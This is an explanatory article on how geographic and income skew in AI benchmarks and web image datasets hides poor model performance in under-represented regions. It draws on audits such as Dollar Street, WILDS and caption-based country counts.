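# Geographic blind spots in AI evaluation datasets and their consequences in deployment

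## How a test set can miss a region

Developers measure how well an AI system works by running it on a test set, also called an evaluation dataset or benchmark, which is a fixed collection of examples with known answers. Most test sets contain far more examples from some parts of the world than from others. A test set has a geographic skew when this mix does not match the places where people will use the system. The system can then score well on the test set and still fail often in places with few examples.

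DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, tested image-recognition services sold by Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai on a photograph of soap from a home in Nepal. The household lived on $288 a month, adjusted for local prices. All five services returned "food" as their first label. Microsoft's also returned cheese, bread and cake, and Google's returned comfort food and spam. The services did somewhat better on a picture of soap from a British home on $1,890 a month. Only IBM's labels included soap, but most of the others included sinks, taps or bathroom fittings. The researchers chose the two pictures as illustrations, so they prove little alone, but in the full experiment, on household photographs from 54 countries, the services also did worse on pictures from poorer homes.

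A sixth system, trained only on public data, had scored 78.8% on ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs that was then the standard test for image recognition. It too labelled the Nepalese soap "food", then "dish" and "fast food".

### What developers use the score for

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes how developers usually build and evaluate a system. Developers split their data into training, validation and test sets, train different versions of the system on the first, compare them on the second, and keep the best. They leave the test data until the end, so that the final score reflects examples the system has never seen. Often they also run the finished system on public benchmarks to compare it with other people's systems. These scores determine which version developers keep, and they carry a lot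 of weight in decisions about whether it is good enough to release or buy.

Suresh and Guttag think "biased data", a common explanation for failures like the soap, covers too much to be useful. They separate skew in the training data, which makes a system bad at something, from skew in the test data, which keeps anyone from noticing. A shortage of training pictures from homes like the Nepalese one would explain the wrong answer, while a shortage of test pictures from such homes would explain how errors of that kind reached customers.

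Gaps in training data and gaps in test data need different fixes. A team that adds Nepalese photographs to its training data may improve the system yet see almost no change in its test score. Adding them only to the test set will clearly reveal the failure but not fix it.

### The arithmetic of an average

Test results usually reach the reader as an average score, one figure for the whole test set. It breaks down like this:

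average score = sum over all regions of (region's share of the examples × score in that region)

Suppose that 95% of a test set's examples come from region A, where the system gets 92% right, and 5% come from region B, where it gets 62% right. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 62, or 90.5%. Few readers who see only that figure would suspect that accuracy in B is 62%. If the same system is deployed where half the users live in B, its accuracy falls to 0.5 × 92 + 0.5 × 62, or 77%, solely because the regional shares have changed.

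The shares also affect which improvements look worthwhile. A one-point gain in A raises the average by 0.95 points, and the same gain in B raises it by 0.05, so it takes 19 points in B to match one in A. A team that raised B to 92% would add 1.5 points to the average, while a team that gained two points in A would add 1.9. A version that gains one point in A and loses ten in B raises the average to 90.95%, so a developer who goes by the average will choose it, even though accuracy for the half-and-half users drops from 77% to 72.5%.

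Something similar happened with facial analysis software. Suresh and Guttag cite earlier work that found commercial systems performed drastically worse on dark-skinned women, who made up 7.4% of the images in one common benchmark and 4.4% in another. A system could misclassify every dark-skinned woman in the second benchmark and still score 95.6%.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a set of benchmarks for testing systems on unfamiliar data, includes a task that uses satellite images to identify what a building or plot of land is for. The standard system averaged 53.0% overall. It scored between 55.4% and 59.1% in Asia, Europe, the Americas and Oceania, but 32.3% in Africa. For the overall average to be as high as it was, Africa can have supplied only about a tenth of the test images.

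Some evidence suggests that years of choosing models by a skewed test have improved them most in the places the test covers best, as one would expect from the arithmetic. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) compared image models' ImageNet scores with their accuracy on photographs from around the world. As ImageNet scores rose, accuracy rose almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa. On a second worldwide set of photographs, better ImageNet scores did not predict a narrower gap. *STAMP* (2026), which presents a way to predict how models will do on unfamiliar data, found that better models were more accurate for homes at every income level but gained more points in the richer ones.

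### Four ways to miss a region

The simplest way for a test set to miss a region is to include no examples from it. The region's share in the formula is then zero, so the average is the same whether the system would score 90% or 10% there. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 13,462 dataset records from the main archive of research papers on language technology and found none that clearly represented 39 of the world's 197 countries. The researchers warn against reading too much into the zeros, because only 18% of the records came with firm evidence of which country they covered, and 74% could not be placed even with indirect clues. Absence is hard to establish when most language datasets have no record of where their material came from.

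More often, a region is in the test set but has too few examples for a reliable score. With five examples, one mistake moves the score by 20 points. If a system gets 62% on region B, the usual 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way with 1,000 examples, 10 with 100 and 19 with 25. Some sites in a widely used test of wildlife photographs supply only a handful of pictures, and *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) calls the raw score at the worst site "extremely brittle" for that reason. Koh and colleagues had the same problem with a test of finding wheat heads in photographs of fields. One Australian session had eight images, most of them with no wheat heads. The system averaged 76.5% there, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points across repeated training runs.

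A dataset can also include many pictures of a region but capture little of its variety. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used captions to identify the countries shown in large web image collections, then estimated how many substantially different images each country had. Countries with more pictures tended to have more varied ones, but the link was only moderate (a rank correlation of 0.54 in one collection). Norway appeared more often than Mexico, but its pictures were less varied, showing mostly mountains, scenic views and bridges.

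The missing pictures are often of the inside of people's homes. For *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) had crowd workers describe 16,000 Flickr pictures, half from four African countries and half from four European countries of similar population. About nine in ten showed public places, and the proportion was practically the same for both continents. But Sierra Leone has about one eighteenth as many Flickr pictures as Switzerland, despite having nearly as many people, so the remaining tenth includes far fewer kitchens and bathrooms.

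Bad labels are the hardest gap to spot, because a region can have plenty of varied examples and still be tested badly. Dollar Street, a collection of household photos, labels clay pots and cooler boxes as "refrigerator", so a system that correctly identifies a clay pot is marked wrong. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) relabelled the photos by what each object is for, such as sleeping or cleaning teeth. When they tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the new labels narrowed the performance gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points, so some of the original gap came from the labels. The researchers also searched the categories of well-known datasets for the 100 rarest objects in their own list, such as the calabash. ImageNet had 8 of them, and GeoDE, a dataset built for geographic variety, had none.

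Collecting more examples does not fix faulty labels, and who applies the labels matters as much as the list of categories. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to judge the same 1,580 English posts, and took the majority verdict in each country. All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa on 74.0%. Randomly mixed groups of the same annotators agreed with each other more than the countries did on average, so ordinary disagreement between individuals does not explain the differences. A hate-speech filter's accuracy therefore depends on whose verdict the test set treats as correct, even when every post is in English.

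### Distribution shift

The general name for this problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. Koh and colleagues treat a dataset as a mixture of domains, such as regions, hospitals or cameras, each with its own weight. The weights in the training data differ from those in the world. Sometimes a domain has no weight in training, so the system has to work somewhere entirely new. In other cases the domains are the same and only their proportions differ, as in the example with regions A and B.

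A domain can also change over time. The satellite system was trained on images taken before 2013. On other images from those years, it scored 69.1% in Africa, higher than in Europe, Asia or the Americas. The 32.3% score came from images taken in 2016 or later. When the researchers replaced some training images with the same number of newer ones, the score in the worst region rose to 48.6%. A shortage of African images cannot fully explain the low score, because Oceania had the fewest training images of any region and the highest score on the newer images. Koh and colleagues suspect that Oceania's buildings look more like those in regions with plenty of data, and that Africa's are more distinctive and may have changed faster.

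A system may score low on a region because the examples there are harder, rather than because the region is unfamiliar. In the wheat test, a system trained on European fields scored 77.1% on European images and 51.2% on images from other continents, a gap of 26 points. To separate the two causes, the researchers trained a second system with some of the other continents' images mixed in and compared both systems on the same non-European fields. The second system scored 13.7 points higher. This comparison may understate the effect of unfamiliarity, but it suggests that a good part of the original gap came from fields where the wheat is harder to pick out.

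Many regional comparisons lack such a control. In *EuraGovExam* (2026), a test built from real civil-service examinations, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 96.1% of Taiwan's questions right and 31.3% of Japan's. Each place's questions come from its own examinations, so the 65-point gap could reflect weaker knowledge of Japan, harder Japanese questions, or both. Averaged over 28 models, Taiwan also scored highest and Japan lowest, which fits either explanation.

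### Who is in the data and who made it

A dataset's represented geography is the set of places it shows or describes, and its producer geography is where its makers work. The soap experiment used photographs from 54 countries, but all the annotators who decided whether an answer was correct were in the United States. DeVries and colleagues thought, from their own reading of the results, that the annotators' location made very little difference.

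In their atlas of language datasets, Nwatu and colleagues compared where datasets were produced with the countries they were about, for the 62 countries with enough records. For 39 of them, foreign institutions had produced most of the datasets about the country. Chinese institutions contributed to 75% of the records about China, while Egyptian institutions contributed to 11% of the records about Egypt. These figures are based on authors' institutions, so an Egyptian researcher at a German university counts as German. Foreign production is not a defect in itself, and much of it comes from collaboration. But producers choose the categories, search words and annotators, so a test set can cover countries around the world while its answers reflect the judgments of only one.

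### Why the skew arises

Test sets miss regions mostly because of convenience. Sending photographers into homes is expensive and downloading pictures is cheap, so most builders of large image datasets download them. DeVries and colleagues describe the usual method, which starts from a list of English nouns and collects pictures that people have tagged with those words. The same searches in Hindi return visibly different pictures. Language also affects which places appear in captions. Basu and colleagues found South American countries in 1.8% of the English captions that named a place, and in 26.4% of the Spanish ones.

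Naggita and colleagues found that African countries with more internet users had more pictures on Flickr, but they found no link between a country's official languages and its number of pictures. They searched by country name in English, which can bring up pictures from other countries. Of the pictures with a recorded location that came back for "Chad", 5% were from Chad and more than half were from the United States.

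Who takes the photographs also differs between countries. In a sample of 2,000 pictures from Sierra Leone, foreigners had taken about 2.7 times as many as locals, while in a matching sample from Switzerland they had taken about a third fewer. The researchers classified photographers by the home town on their profiles, so a Sierra Leonean who lives in London and photographs a family visit counts as a foreigner.

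## Where the pictures in large image datasets come from

Most pictures collected from the web have no reliable record of the country they show. To estimate how many of a dataset's pictures come from each country, researchers have to infer the country from clues such as the web address, the photo's coordinates or the caption. Each clue is available for only some of the pictures, and those may differ from the rest.

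### Web addresses and photo coordinates

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) estimated which countries the pictures came from in two collections that many developers used. ImageNet had 14 million pictures in the release they examined, and Open Images had links to about 9 million freely licensed ones. The researchers, who worked at Google, used web-address data and surrounding text to estimate a country for about 2 million of the Open Images pictures and a smaller proportion of ImageNet.

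Among the Open Images pictures whose country could be identified, more than 32% came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. China supplied 1% and India 2%. ImageNet's distribution was similar, with about 45% from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

These percentages leave out the 7 million Open Images pictures with no estimated country. Pictures identified as American make up about 7% of the whole dataset, a share that would rise to 85% if every unplaced picture were also American. The researchers said that the pictures they could place might not be a uniform sample, but they thought errors in the estimates were unlikely to change the broad pattern.

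The researchers then checked whether classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, did worse on pictures from elsewhere. They tested two ready-made classifiers of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and one on Open Images, on new pictures gathered in two ways. First, they asked crowd workers in Hyderabad, India, to search the web for pictures that matched labels such as "bridegroom" and came from a community the workers identified with. The workers struggled with some labels, including "infielder", a baseball position, and Captain America. Second, the researchers picked 15 countries and drew pictures of subjects such as bridegrooms, police officers and greengrocers from a large collection of web images with estimated locations.

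For each picture, the researchers looked at the probability that each classifier gave to the correct label. Both classifiers gave the Hyderabad bridegrooms far lower probabilities than the bridegrooms in the standard test sets. The ImageNet classifier often labelled them "chain mail", a kind of armour, and sometimes "academic gown" or "vestment". When the researchers mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the label, the face stood out in every case they looked at, so the wedding clothes may not explain the errors.

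In the 15-country set, images of American bridegrooms mostly got high probabilities for the label "bridegroom", while the probabilities for images from Ethiopia and Pakistan were spread across the whole range. For some other labels, the probabilities were similar across countries.

The researchers published graphs of these probabilities but no error rates, so how much the error rates differed is unknown. An image classifier also helped select the pictures from the 15 countries, so the selection probably left out bridegrooms that no classifier would recognise. This may have made the gap look smaller than it is. Because the researchers did not change the training data, they could not show that a shortage of Indian or Ethiopian pictures caused the low probabilities.

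Two years later, DeVries and colleagues studied ImageNet, Open Images and COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. Many pictures in these datasets come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, which has coordinates for some of its photos. The researchers plotted these coordinates and compared the result with a map of world population. Africa, India, China and South-East Asia had far fewer pictures than their populations would suggest. This broadly supports the 2017 count, but the researchers published only density maps, without country percentages, so their results can't confirm its figures.

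Pictures from some countries are also more likely to have coordinates than pictures from others. When Naggita and colleagues searched Flickr for each African country by name, 26% of the results for Cape Verde had coordinates, compared with 7% for Rwanda. The search for South Africa returned about twice as many pictures as the one for Rwanda, but more than seven times as many with coordinates. Assuming the searches returned pictures of the right places, a map of the pictures with coordinates would therefore exaggerate the difference in the number of pictures from South Africa and Rwanda.

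### English search words

DeVries and colleagues thought that searching with English nouns explained part of the skew, because it misses images tagged only in another language. Some clothes, festivals and household items have no English name, so dataset builders never put them on their lists of search terms. Other languages also have several words for some things that English covers with one.

Even when a word translates exactly, searching for it in English and Hindi can return different pictures. The researchers searched Flickr for words such as "wedding" and "spices" in both languages and printed a few results from each search. They did not count or measure anything, so the comparison does not show how common the problem is. It does suggest that adding more pictures from India would not be enough if dataset builders still found them all with English words.

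### Reading the country from the caption

Newer collections are far larger and pair each web picture with the text that appeared alongside it. Developers mostly use them to train, not test, models that match pictures with text or generate pictures from a description.

In February 2026, Basu and colleagues examined three large image datasets: Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and CC12M. For each of 20 common things, including houses, kitchens, roads, hotels, flags and wedding dresses, they sampled up to a million captions from each dataset.

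Matching captions against a list of place names works badly, because "Buffalo" can be a city or an animal and "Cambridge" is in both Britain and the United States. The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three steps:

1. The model picks out the place name in the caption, if there is one.
2. A search of GeoNames, a database of place names, returns the ten closest matches with their countries.
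3. The model reads the caption again alongside these matches and chooses a country.

A separate classifier then removed pictures in which the object was not visible, such as a photo captioned "house" that showed only the people who lived there.

The researchers checked the method on 5,000 captions they had labelled by hand. It found 93% of the countries, and 91% of its answers were correct. Simple matching of place names was about as precise but found only 28% of the countries.

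Averaged over the three collections, the United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions with an identifiable country, and African countries accounted for 3.8%. In each collection, 15 countries supplied between 71% and 77% of these captions, and 12 of the 15 were the same in all three. The mix varied by object. In Re-LAION2B-en, North America had 69% of the valleys, Europe had 61% of the houses and Asia had 40% of the jewellery.

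The number of captions for each country closely followed the total size of its economy, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.84 in the three collections. A correlation of 1 would mean that the countries were in exactly the same order. In Re-LAION2B-en, the correlation was only 0.26 with population and 0.22 with income per person. Houses were the main exception to the link with economic size, with a correlation of 0.28.

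Basu and colleagues also compared the counts with how common eight of the things are in each country. They treated a country as under-represented if its share of the captions was less than two thirds of its real share. For houses, which they compared with numbers of households, 47.5% of countries were under-represented. On average across the eight things, 34% of countries were under-represented and almost as many were over-represented. Some of the comparison figures were rough, such as jewellery exports for jewellery and average elevation for mountains.

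The geographic mix of the captions varied much more with language than with the choice of collection. The researchers translated Spanish, Greek, Japanese and Hindi captions from the same family of data into English and applied the same method. Each row below gives the percentage of captions with an identified location that came from each continent, averaged over the things they studied.

| Caption language | North America | South America | Europe | Asia | Africa | Oceania |
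|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8 | 1.6 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Spanish | 18.0 | 26.4 | 40.9 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Greek | 20.2 | 3.6 | 47.4 | 21.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Japanese | 14.7 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 70.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Hindi | 2.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 92.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Captions in a given language mostly describe places where people speak it. Africa's share is below 4% for each of the five languages, so no mixture of them would raise it above that. The researchers did not try Swahili, Arabic, French or Portuguese, which might raise it further.

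### A second count with a simpler method

Nayeem and Rafiei published a similar audit, *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, in October 2026. They covered DataComp1B and CC12M again and added captions from Wikipedia, Reddit and COYO-700M, another large web collection. They matched the text against a fixed list of 3,413 country names, nationalities and cities, without using a language model. A country name scored four points, a nationality three and a city two. They assigned each caption to the country with the most points and discarded ties.

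The United States came first in four of the five collections, with between 13.6% and 21.2% of the located captions. In CC12M, Iceland came first with 10.2%, just ahead of the United States with 10.0%. Nayeem and Rafiei suspect that repeated websites or blocks of similar text caused Iceland's high share. The Reddit figures should also be treated with caution, because the sample was so small that Canada, China, Germany and India had only two captions each.

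Countries' share of captions was also strongly linked to their wealth. Share of world GDP accounted for about 61% of the variation in caption share (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 25% for population and 11% for internet use. Adding any of the other factors to GDP barely improved the fit. Replacing the English Wikipedia captions with an equal mix of French, German, Spanish and Japanese ones cut the American share from 20.0% to 8.5%, but the ten largest economies still had 53.5% of the captions. This is partly to be expected with these languages, since Germany, Japan and France are large economies.

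The two audits agree on the general pattern but not on the American share. Among DataComp1B captions with an identified location, Basu and colleagues put North America at 33.6%, while Nayeem and Rafiei put the United States at 13.6%. Some of the difference comes from sampling, because Basu and colleagues looked only at captions about 20 things. Nayeem and Rafiei's list of place names probably matters as well, because American captions often give a town or state without the country, and the list had only 294 city entries. Basu and colleagues told their language model to count any American state or city as the United States.

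A result in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) fits this explanation. The paper covered an earlier collection of web pictures and counted only country names and adjectives such as "French". The United States came third overall but first among pictures that showed a person. To judge whether the United States leads a dataset, or by how much, a reader therefore needs to know how the researchers recognised American captions.

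### What the counts leave out

Among the English captions that Basu and colleagues studied, 55% in Re-LAION2B-en and 58% in the other two collections had no usable place name. The proportion varied widely by subject. In Re-LAION2B-en it was 13% for islands and 17% for hotels, but 83% for kitchens, 85% for living rooms and 88% for toilets. Caption counts therefore provide the least evidence about where pictures of home interiors come from, and home interiors are also where the image services had trouble with the Nepalese soap.

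Whether a caption names a place depends on why someone wrote it. A hotel or an estate agent has to give the town. Someone in Ohio who posts a photo of a new kitchen for friends has no reason to write "United States", while a tourist in Morocco might well mention Morocco. If writers mostly name places that are unusual to them or their readers, caption counts will underestimate the share of images from the countries where most writers live. This seems likely, but none of the audits measured it. If the counts do underestimate the United States, the real skew toward it is larger than the measured skew.

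A place name in a caption also may not match the photo's location. A Moroccan lamp, for example, may be in a shop in Ohio. Some place names are also ambiguous, as in the Flickr search for "Chad". In the same study, 30% of the pictures with a known location returned for "Guinea" were from Papua New Guinea.

Estimating a location from the image alone has problems too. Basu and colleagues tested several systems that do this. GeoCLIP, the best of the specialised ones, identified the right country for 60% of hill pictures but only 20% of kitchen pictures, and the right continent for half of the kitchen pictures. The tests used countries taken from captions as the correct answers, so some of the errors may have been in the captions. Large commercial models are probably better, but the researchers found no reliable way to check them on web collections, where nobody has recorded the true locations.

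A correct count would still say nothing about variety, which Basu and colleagues measured with the Vendi score:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

To calculate the score, they compared every picture in the set with every other, put the similarities in a table and divided each one by the number of pictures. The λs are the eigenvalues of that table, which show how the pictures fall into distinct groups. A hundred copies of one photo score 1, fifty copies each of two completely different photos score 2, and a hundred completely different photos score 100.

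Norway had 715 road pictures in the sample and scored 8.8, while Mexico had 274 and scored 14.0. Part of Mexico's lead came from people and cars in the pictures, so a high score does not necessarily mean a wide range of roads.

Pictures can also be unevenly spread within a country. Naggita and colleagues matched the coordinates of African photos to estimates of local wealth. In most countries, middle-income areas supplied the most pictures and the poorest areas the fewest. Algeria's pictures came mainly from wealthy parts of the big cities, while Madagascar's came mainly from poor areas along main roads near national parks, where tourists probably took them. More pictures from the same sources would raise Madagascar's count without showing much more of how people there live.

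### Whether a more even mix improves performance

None of these audits included training a model on a more balanced dataset. DeVries and colleagues suggested resampling pictures by region but did not try it. Oceania scored high in the satellite test despite having few training images, which is a reason to doubt that resampling would help. The closest evidence comes from two experiments that changed the languages of the training captions.

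In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained some models only on web pictures with English captions, which is common practice, and others on a worldwide set with the non-English captions translated into English. They trained each version three times, using 10 billion picture-caption pairs each time. Accuracy at naming landmarks around the world rose from 43.8% with the English-only data to 49.5% with the worldwide data. The English-only models sometimes mistook foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as Tehran's Milad Tower for Toronto's CN Tower.

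Gains on ordinary objects were smaller. Accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.8% on GeoDE and from 48.5% to 50.0% on Dollar Street, where the gap between the poorest and richest homes also narrowed. Without translation, the gains shrank to 0.2 and 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from normal variation between training runs.

ImageNet accuracy, however, fell from 70.4% to 68.2%, and scores for matching pictures with captions on COCO fell by about five points. A developer who chose between the two models by the standard tests would have picked the one that did worse on pictures from around the world. This tradeoff may be avoidable, because models trained first on worldwide data and then briefly on English captions matched the English-only ones on the standard tests and kept an advantage on pictures from around the world.

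In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) studied a common way to filter web data, in which a model scores how well each picture matches its caption and the dataset builder keeps the highest scorers. English captions made up about a third of the raw data but most of what survived the filter. When the researchers translated all 128 million captions into English and filtered again, many more pictures whose original captions were in other languages got through.

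A model trained on the new selection scored 70.9% in its worst region on GeoDE, up from 68.8%, and its score rose most in Africa. ImageNet accuracy also rose, from 31.6% to 32.9%. To check whether translation alone explained the gains, the researchers kept the original pictures but used translated captions. Both scores fell, which suggests the gains came from the newly selected pictures.

The two experiments gave conflicting results on ImageNet, perhaps because of scale. Nguyen and colleagues used tens of millions of pictures, a small enough set that adding good pictures of any kind may help, while Pouget and colleagues had far more English data. Both teams found that a wider range of languages improved results on worldwide tests. Neither tried to equalise the number of pictures per country, so their results don't show that equal numbers would work better than a broad but uneven mix.

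A dataset with equal numbers of Flickr pictures from each country would be small. Naggita and colleagues found only 776 pictures with coordinates for São Tomé and Príncipe. Taking that many from each of Africa's 54 countries would give fewer than 42,000 pictures, compared with 9 million in Open Images. About 80% of the pictures in the African searches had "All Rights Reserved" licences, so a dataset builder who respected copyright could use far fewer.

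## Object recognition and household income in the Dollar Street tests

Dollar Street gives the location and income of each household it shows. Pictures from the web rarely come with a reliable location, and almost never with household income. Photographers visited homes around the world for Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, and took pictures of the same list of everyday things in each, such as stoves, toothbrushes and front doors. The project's creators argue that homes look different mostly because of income, and less because of country than people tend to think.

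Each home's income figure is based on what the household reported earning and consuming over a year. Gapminder adjusts this for local prices, converts it to dollars a month and divides it by the size of the household, counting children and additional adults as less than one person each. A figure of $50 a month means roughly $50 for a single adult. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, counted 38,479 pictures from 63 countries in the version they used, with incomes from $27 to $19,671 a month. These included 45 pictures from Canada and 4,704 from India.

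### The 2019 experiment

DeVries and colleagues used an earlier version, which had photos in 135 classes from 264 homes in 54 countries. They dropped abstract classes such as "most loved item", which left 117 classes and 20,455 photos. They ran these photos through the five commercial services from the soap example, as they stood in February 2019, and through the sixth system, which was trained on public data.

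Each system returned a ranked list of labels. The researchers showed the first five to a person, along with the picture and its Dollar Street label, and counted the answer as right if the person thought any of the five matched the label. The share of right answers is called accuracy@5. Human judges could accept "couch" where Dollar Street has "sofa", while a simple comparison of words would count it as wrong.

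The researchers then sorted the pictures by income into bins of about 2,372 each and averaged the six systems' scores in each bin. Accuracy was about 10 points lower on pictures from homes with incomes below $50 a month than on pictures from homes with incomes above $3,500. All six systems did worse on poorer homes, and for some the gap was larger than 10 points. Accuracy was also about 15 points higher on pictures from the United States than on pictures from Somalia or Burkina Faso. The researchers worked at Facebook, whose own private system did about as well in each country as the other six.

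The paper's introduction reverses the main result by mistake. It gives the error rate as about 10% lower for the poorest homes, which would mean that the services worked better there, but the results section and graph show the opposite. The introduction also puts the gap between the United States and the two African countries at 15 to 20 points, while the results section puts it at about 15.

With 2,372 pictures in a bin, the usual margin of error on an accuracy of 75% is under two points, so a 10-point gap is unlikely to come from chance in the choice of pictures. Chance in the choice of homes is a bigger worry, because each bin would cover only about 30 homes if every home supplied the same number of pictures, and photos from one home share its lighting, walls and furniture. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) introduced a version of the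 test that computes scores over households instead of pictures, so a home with many photos counts no more than one with few.

Poor homes are mostly in poor countries, so the income gap could reflect differences between countries. To check, DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the 2,221 pictures from India. Accuracy still rose with income, so country cannot be the whole explanation. But each Indian income bin had only about 200 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about six points either way, and the researchers published a graph without stating the size of the gap. It is therefore unclear how much of the original 10-point gap comes from income alone.

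The opposite check, comparing equally poor homes in different regions, is harder. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) counted 2,141 low-income pictures from Africa in Dollar Street and none from Europe. More than half of the African pictures showed low-income homes, and only 7% showed high-income ones. Any performance gap between Africa and Europe on Dollar Street is therefore partly due to income.

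### What counts as a right answer

Part of the income gap may come from the labels, because Dollar Street often names an object by its function. DeVries and colleagues noticed this in the classes with the largest gaps, where, for example, pots in poorer homes were labelled "refrigerators". Objects with that label in rich homes are nearly always refrigerators, so labels like this mainly lower the scores of poor homes.

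Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea found that pictures labelled "toilet paper" from some homes showed grass, leaves, newspaper or water. The *Culture Affordance Atlas*, by Nwatu and colleagues, includes a "toothpaste" picture of charcoal, which a household in Malawi living on $84 a month used to clean their teeth.

Estimates of how often the labels are wrong vary widely. Gustafson and colleagues had ten annotators in South-East Asia check about 14,000 of the pictures, and they disputed the labels of 2,476 (18.1%). A second group, from countries including India, Nigeria, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, reviewed the disputed pictures and rejected the label a little less than half the time, which suggests that people would reject roughly one label in twelve overall. They disagreed most about toilet paper (88.4%) and refrigerators (83.5%), and least about medication (10%).

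The atlas has a much higher figure. Nwatu and colleagues used software to name the object in each picture and a language model to compare that name with the label. The two didn't match in 38.25% of cases, averaged over topics. Some of the difference could be because a person may accept "bed" for a straw mat when a program comparing the two words does not.

Another weakness of the 2019 experiment is that all the judges were in the United States. The second group's answers give some support to DeVries and colleagues' view that the judges' location made little difference. People from the region where a picture was taken rejected its label slightly more often than others did, 49.1% of the time against 46.8%. If the labels reflected local knowledge that outsiders lacked, people from the region should have rejected them less often. However, the second group judged the labels themselves, not a recognition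 system's answers.

A 2023 experiment by Nwatu and colleagues shows that labels can't explain the whole gap. They tested how well CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could find pictures by topic. For a topic with 100 pictures, they took the 100 pictures that CLIP matched most closely with the topic's name and counted how many belonged to that topic. CLIP found 86.5% of the toilet paper pictures from the richest quarter of the dataset and 7.3% of those from the poorest. Much of that difference is surely due to pictures labeled toilet paper that show newspaper or leaves. But CLIP also found more than 80% of the toilets and wardrobes in the richest quarter and less than 15% in the poorest, even though "toilet" is an accurate label for a pit latrine.

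Across all topics, CLIP missed 86.5% of the pictures from the poorest quarter. This figure looks worse than an ordinary error rate would because the method makes pictures compete for a limited number of places on a list. If CLIP scores pictures from rich homes slightly higher, they can push out nearly all the others. Even so, the pattern appeared in 137 of the 199 topics that had pictures from all four income groups.

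Researchers can also reword the labels and see whether the gap shrinks. When Nwatu and colleagues described objects by function in the atlas project, the gap narrowed by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 for a newer model, SigLIP 2. But searches with the new wording also returned fewer of the right pictures overall. For example, "an object that cleans dishes and utensils" returned pictures of the utensils. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from worse results in rich homes. Combining the name and the function, as in "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better, raising the poorer groups' scores noticeably and lowering the richer groups' scores slightly.

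An earlier paper by Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (2024), tried changing the search text in other ways. Translating it into other languages did not close the gap, but adding a country or an income level brought up more pictures from poor homes. This helps only people who know what to add, and it does not help someone who photographs their own kitchen and asks what an object is.

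### Texture, lighting and hidden objects

DeVries and colleagues suggested that the services failed because objects looked different in poorer homes or appeared in unusual settings, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom. They had only a few examples to go on. Gustafson and colleagues tested the idea by recording how each of their 14,000 pictures differed from a typical one:

1. For each class, they chose three typical pictures, usually the ones that a standard recognition model had identified correctly with the most confidence.
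2. An annotator compared every other picture in the class with these three and ticked any of 16 factors that set it apart, such as pose, background, texture, darker lighting or something blocking the view.
3. The researchers ran recognition models on the pictures and checked which factors were unusually common among the errors.

For the last step they used an error ratio:

error ratio = (factor's share of the errors − factor's share of all pictures) / factor's share of all pictures

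If 5% of all pictures have a factor and 10% of the misidentified ones do, the ratio is 1, meaning that the factor is twice as common among misidentified pictures as among all pictures. A ratio of 0 means that it is equally common in both.

Annotators ticked an average of 3.2 factors per picture. Most factors were about as common in poor homes as in rich ones, but annotators ticked texture for 10.2% of low-income pictures, 4.2% of medium-income ones and 2.0% of high-income ones. Texture was also the factor most closely linked with CLIP's errors in low-income homes, with a ratio of 1.7, followed by blocked views at 1.2 and darker lighting at 0.9. In high-income homes, the strongest link was with objects that looked small in the picture, at 2.8.

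The researchers also looked for simpler explanations, but a picture's resolution had almost no correlation with whether a model identified the object correctly. The models also did not do much better on classes with more training pictures. Accuracy dropped about three times as much for classes that looked most different in rich and poor homes, such as roofs and ceilings, as for classes that looked most alike, such as pens and phones.

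These links do not prove that unusual textures cause the errors. The typical pictures were the ones easiest for a recognition model, so a picture that differs from them is more likely to be hard for models in general. Texture was also marked in too few pictures to account for the whole gap. CLIP's accuracy fell by 25.7% from high-income to low-income homes. Even if CLIP had misidentified every low-income picture marked for texture, those errors would lower its accuracy on low-income pictures by only about 10 points.

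Gustafson and colleagues then compared a standard model with one of the same design that other researchers had trained to rely less on texture. Accuracy@5 rose from 32.2% to 33.0% overall. On pictures marked for texture, it rose from 25.2% to 29.3% for low-income households and from 18.6% to 21.6% for Africa. Probably only a few hundred low-income pictures had that mark, so the 4.1-point gain amounts to between ten and twenty more correct answers.

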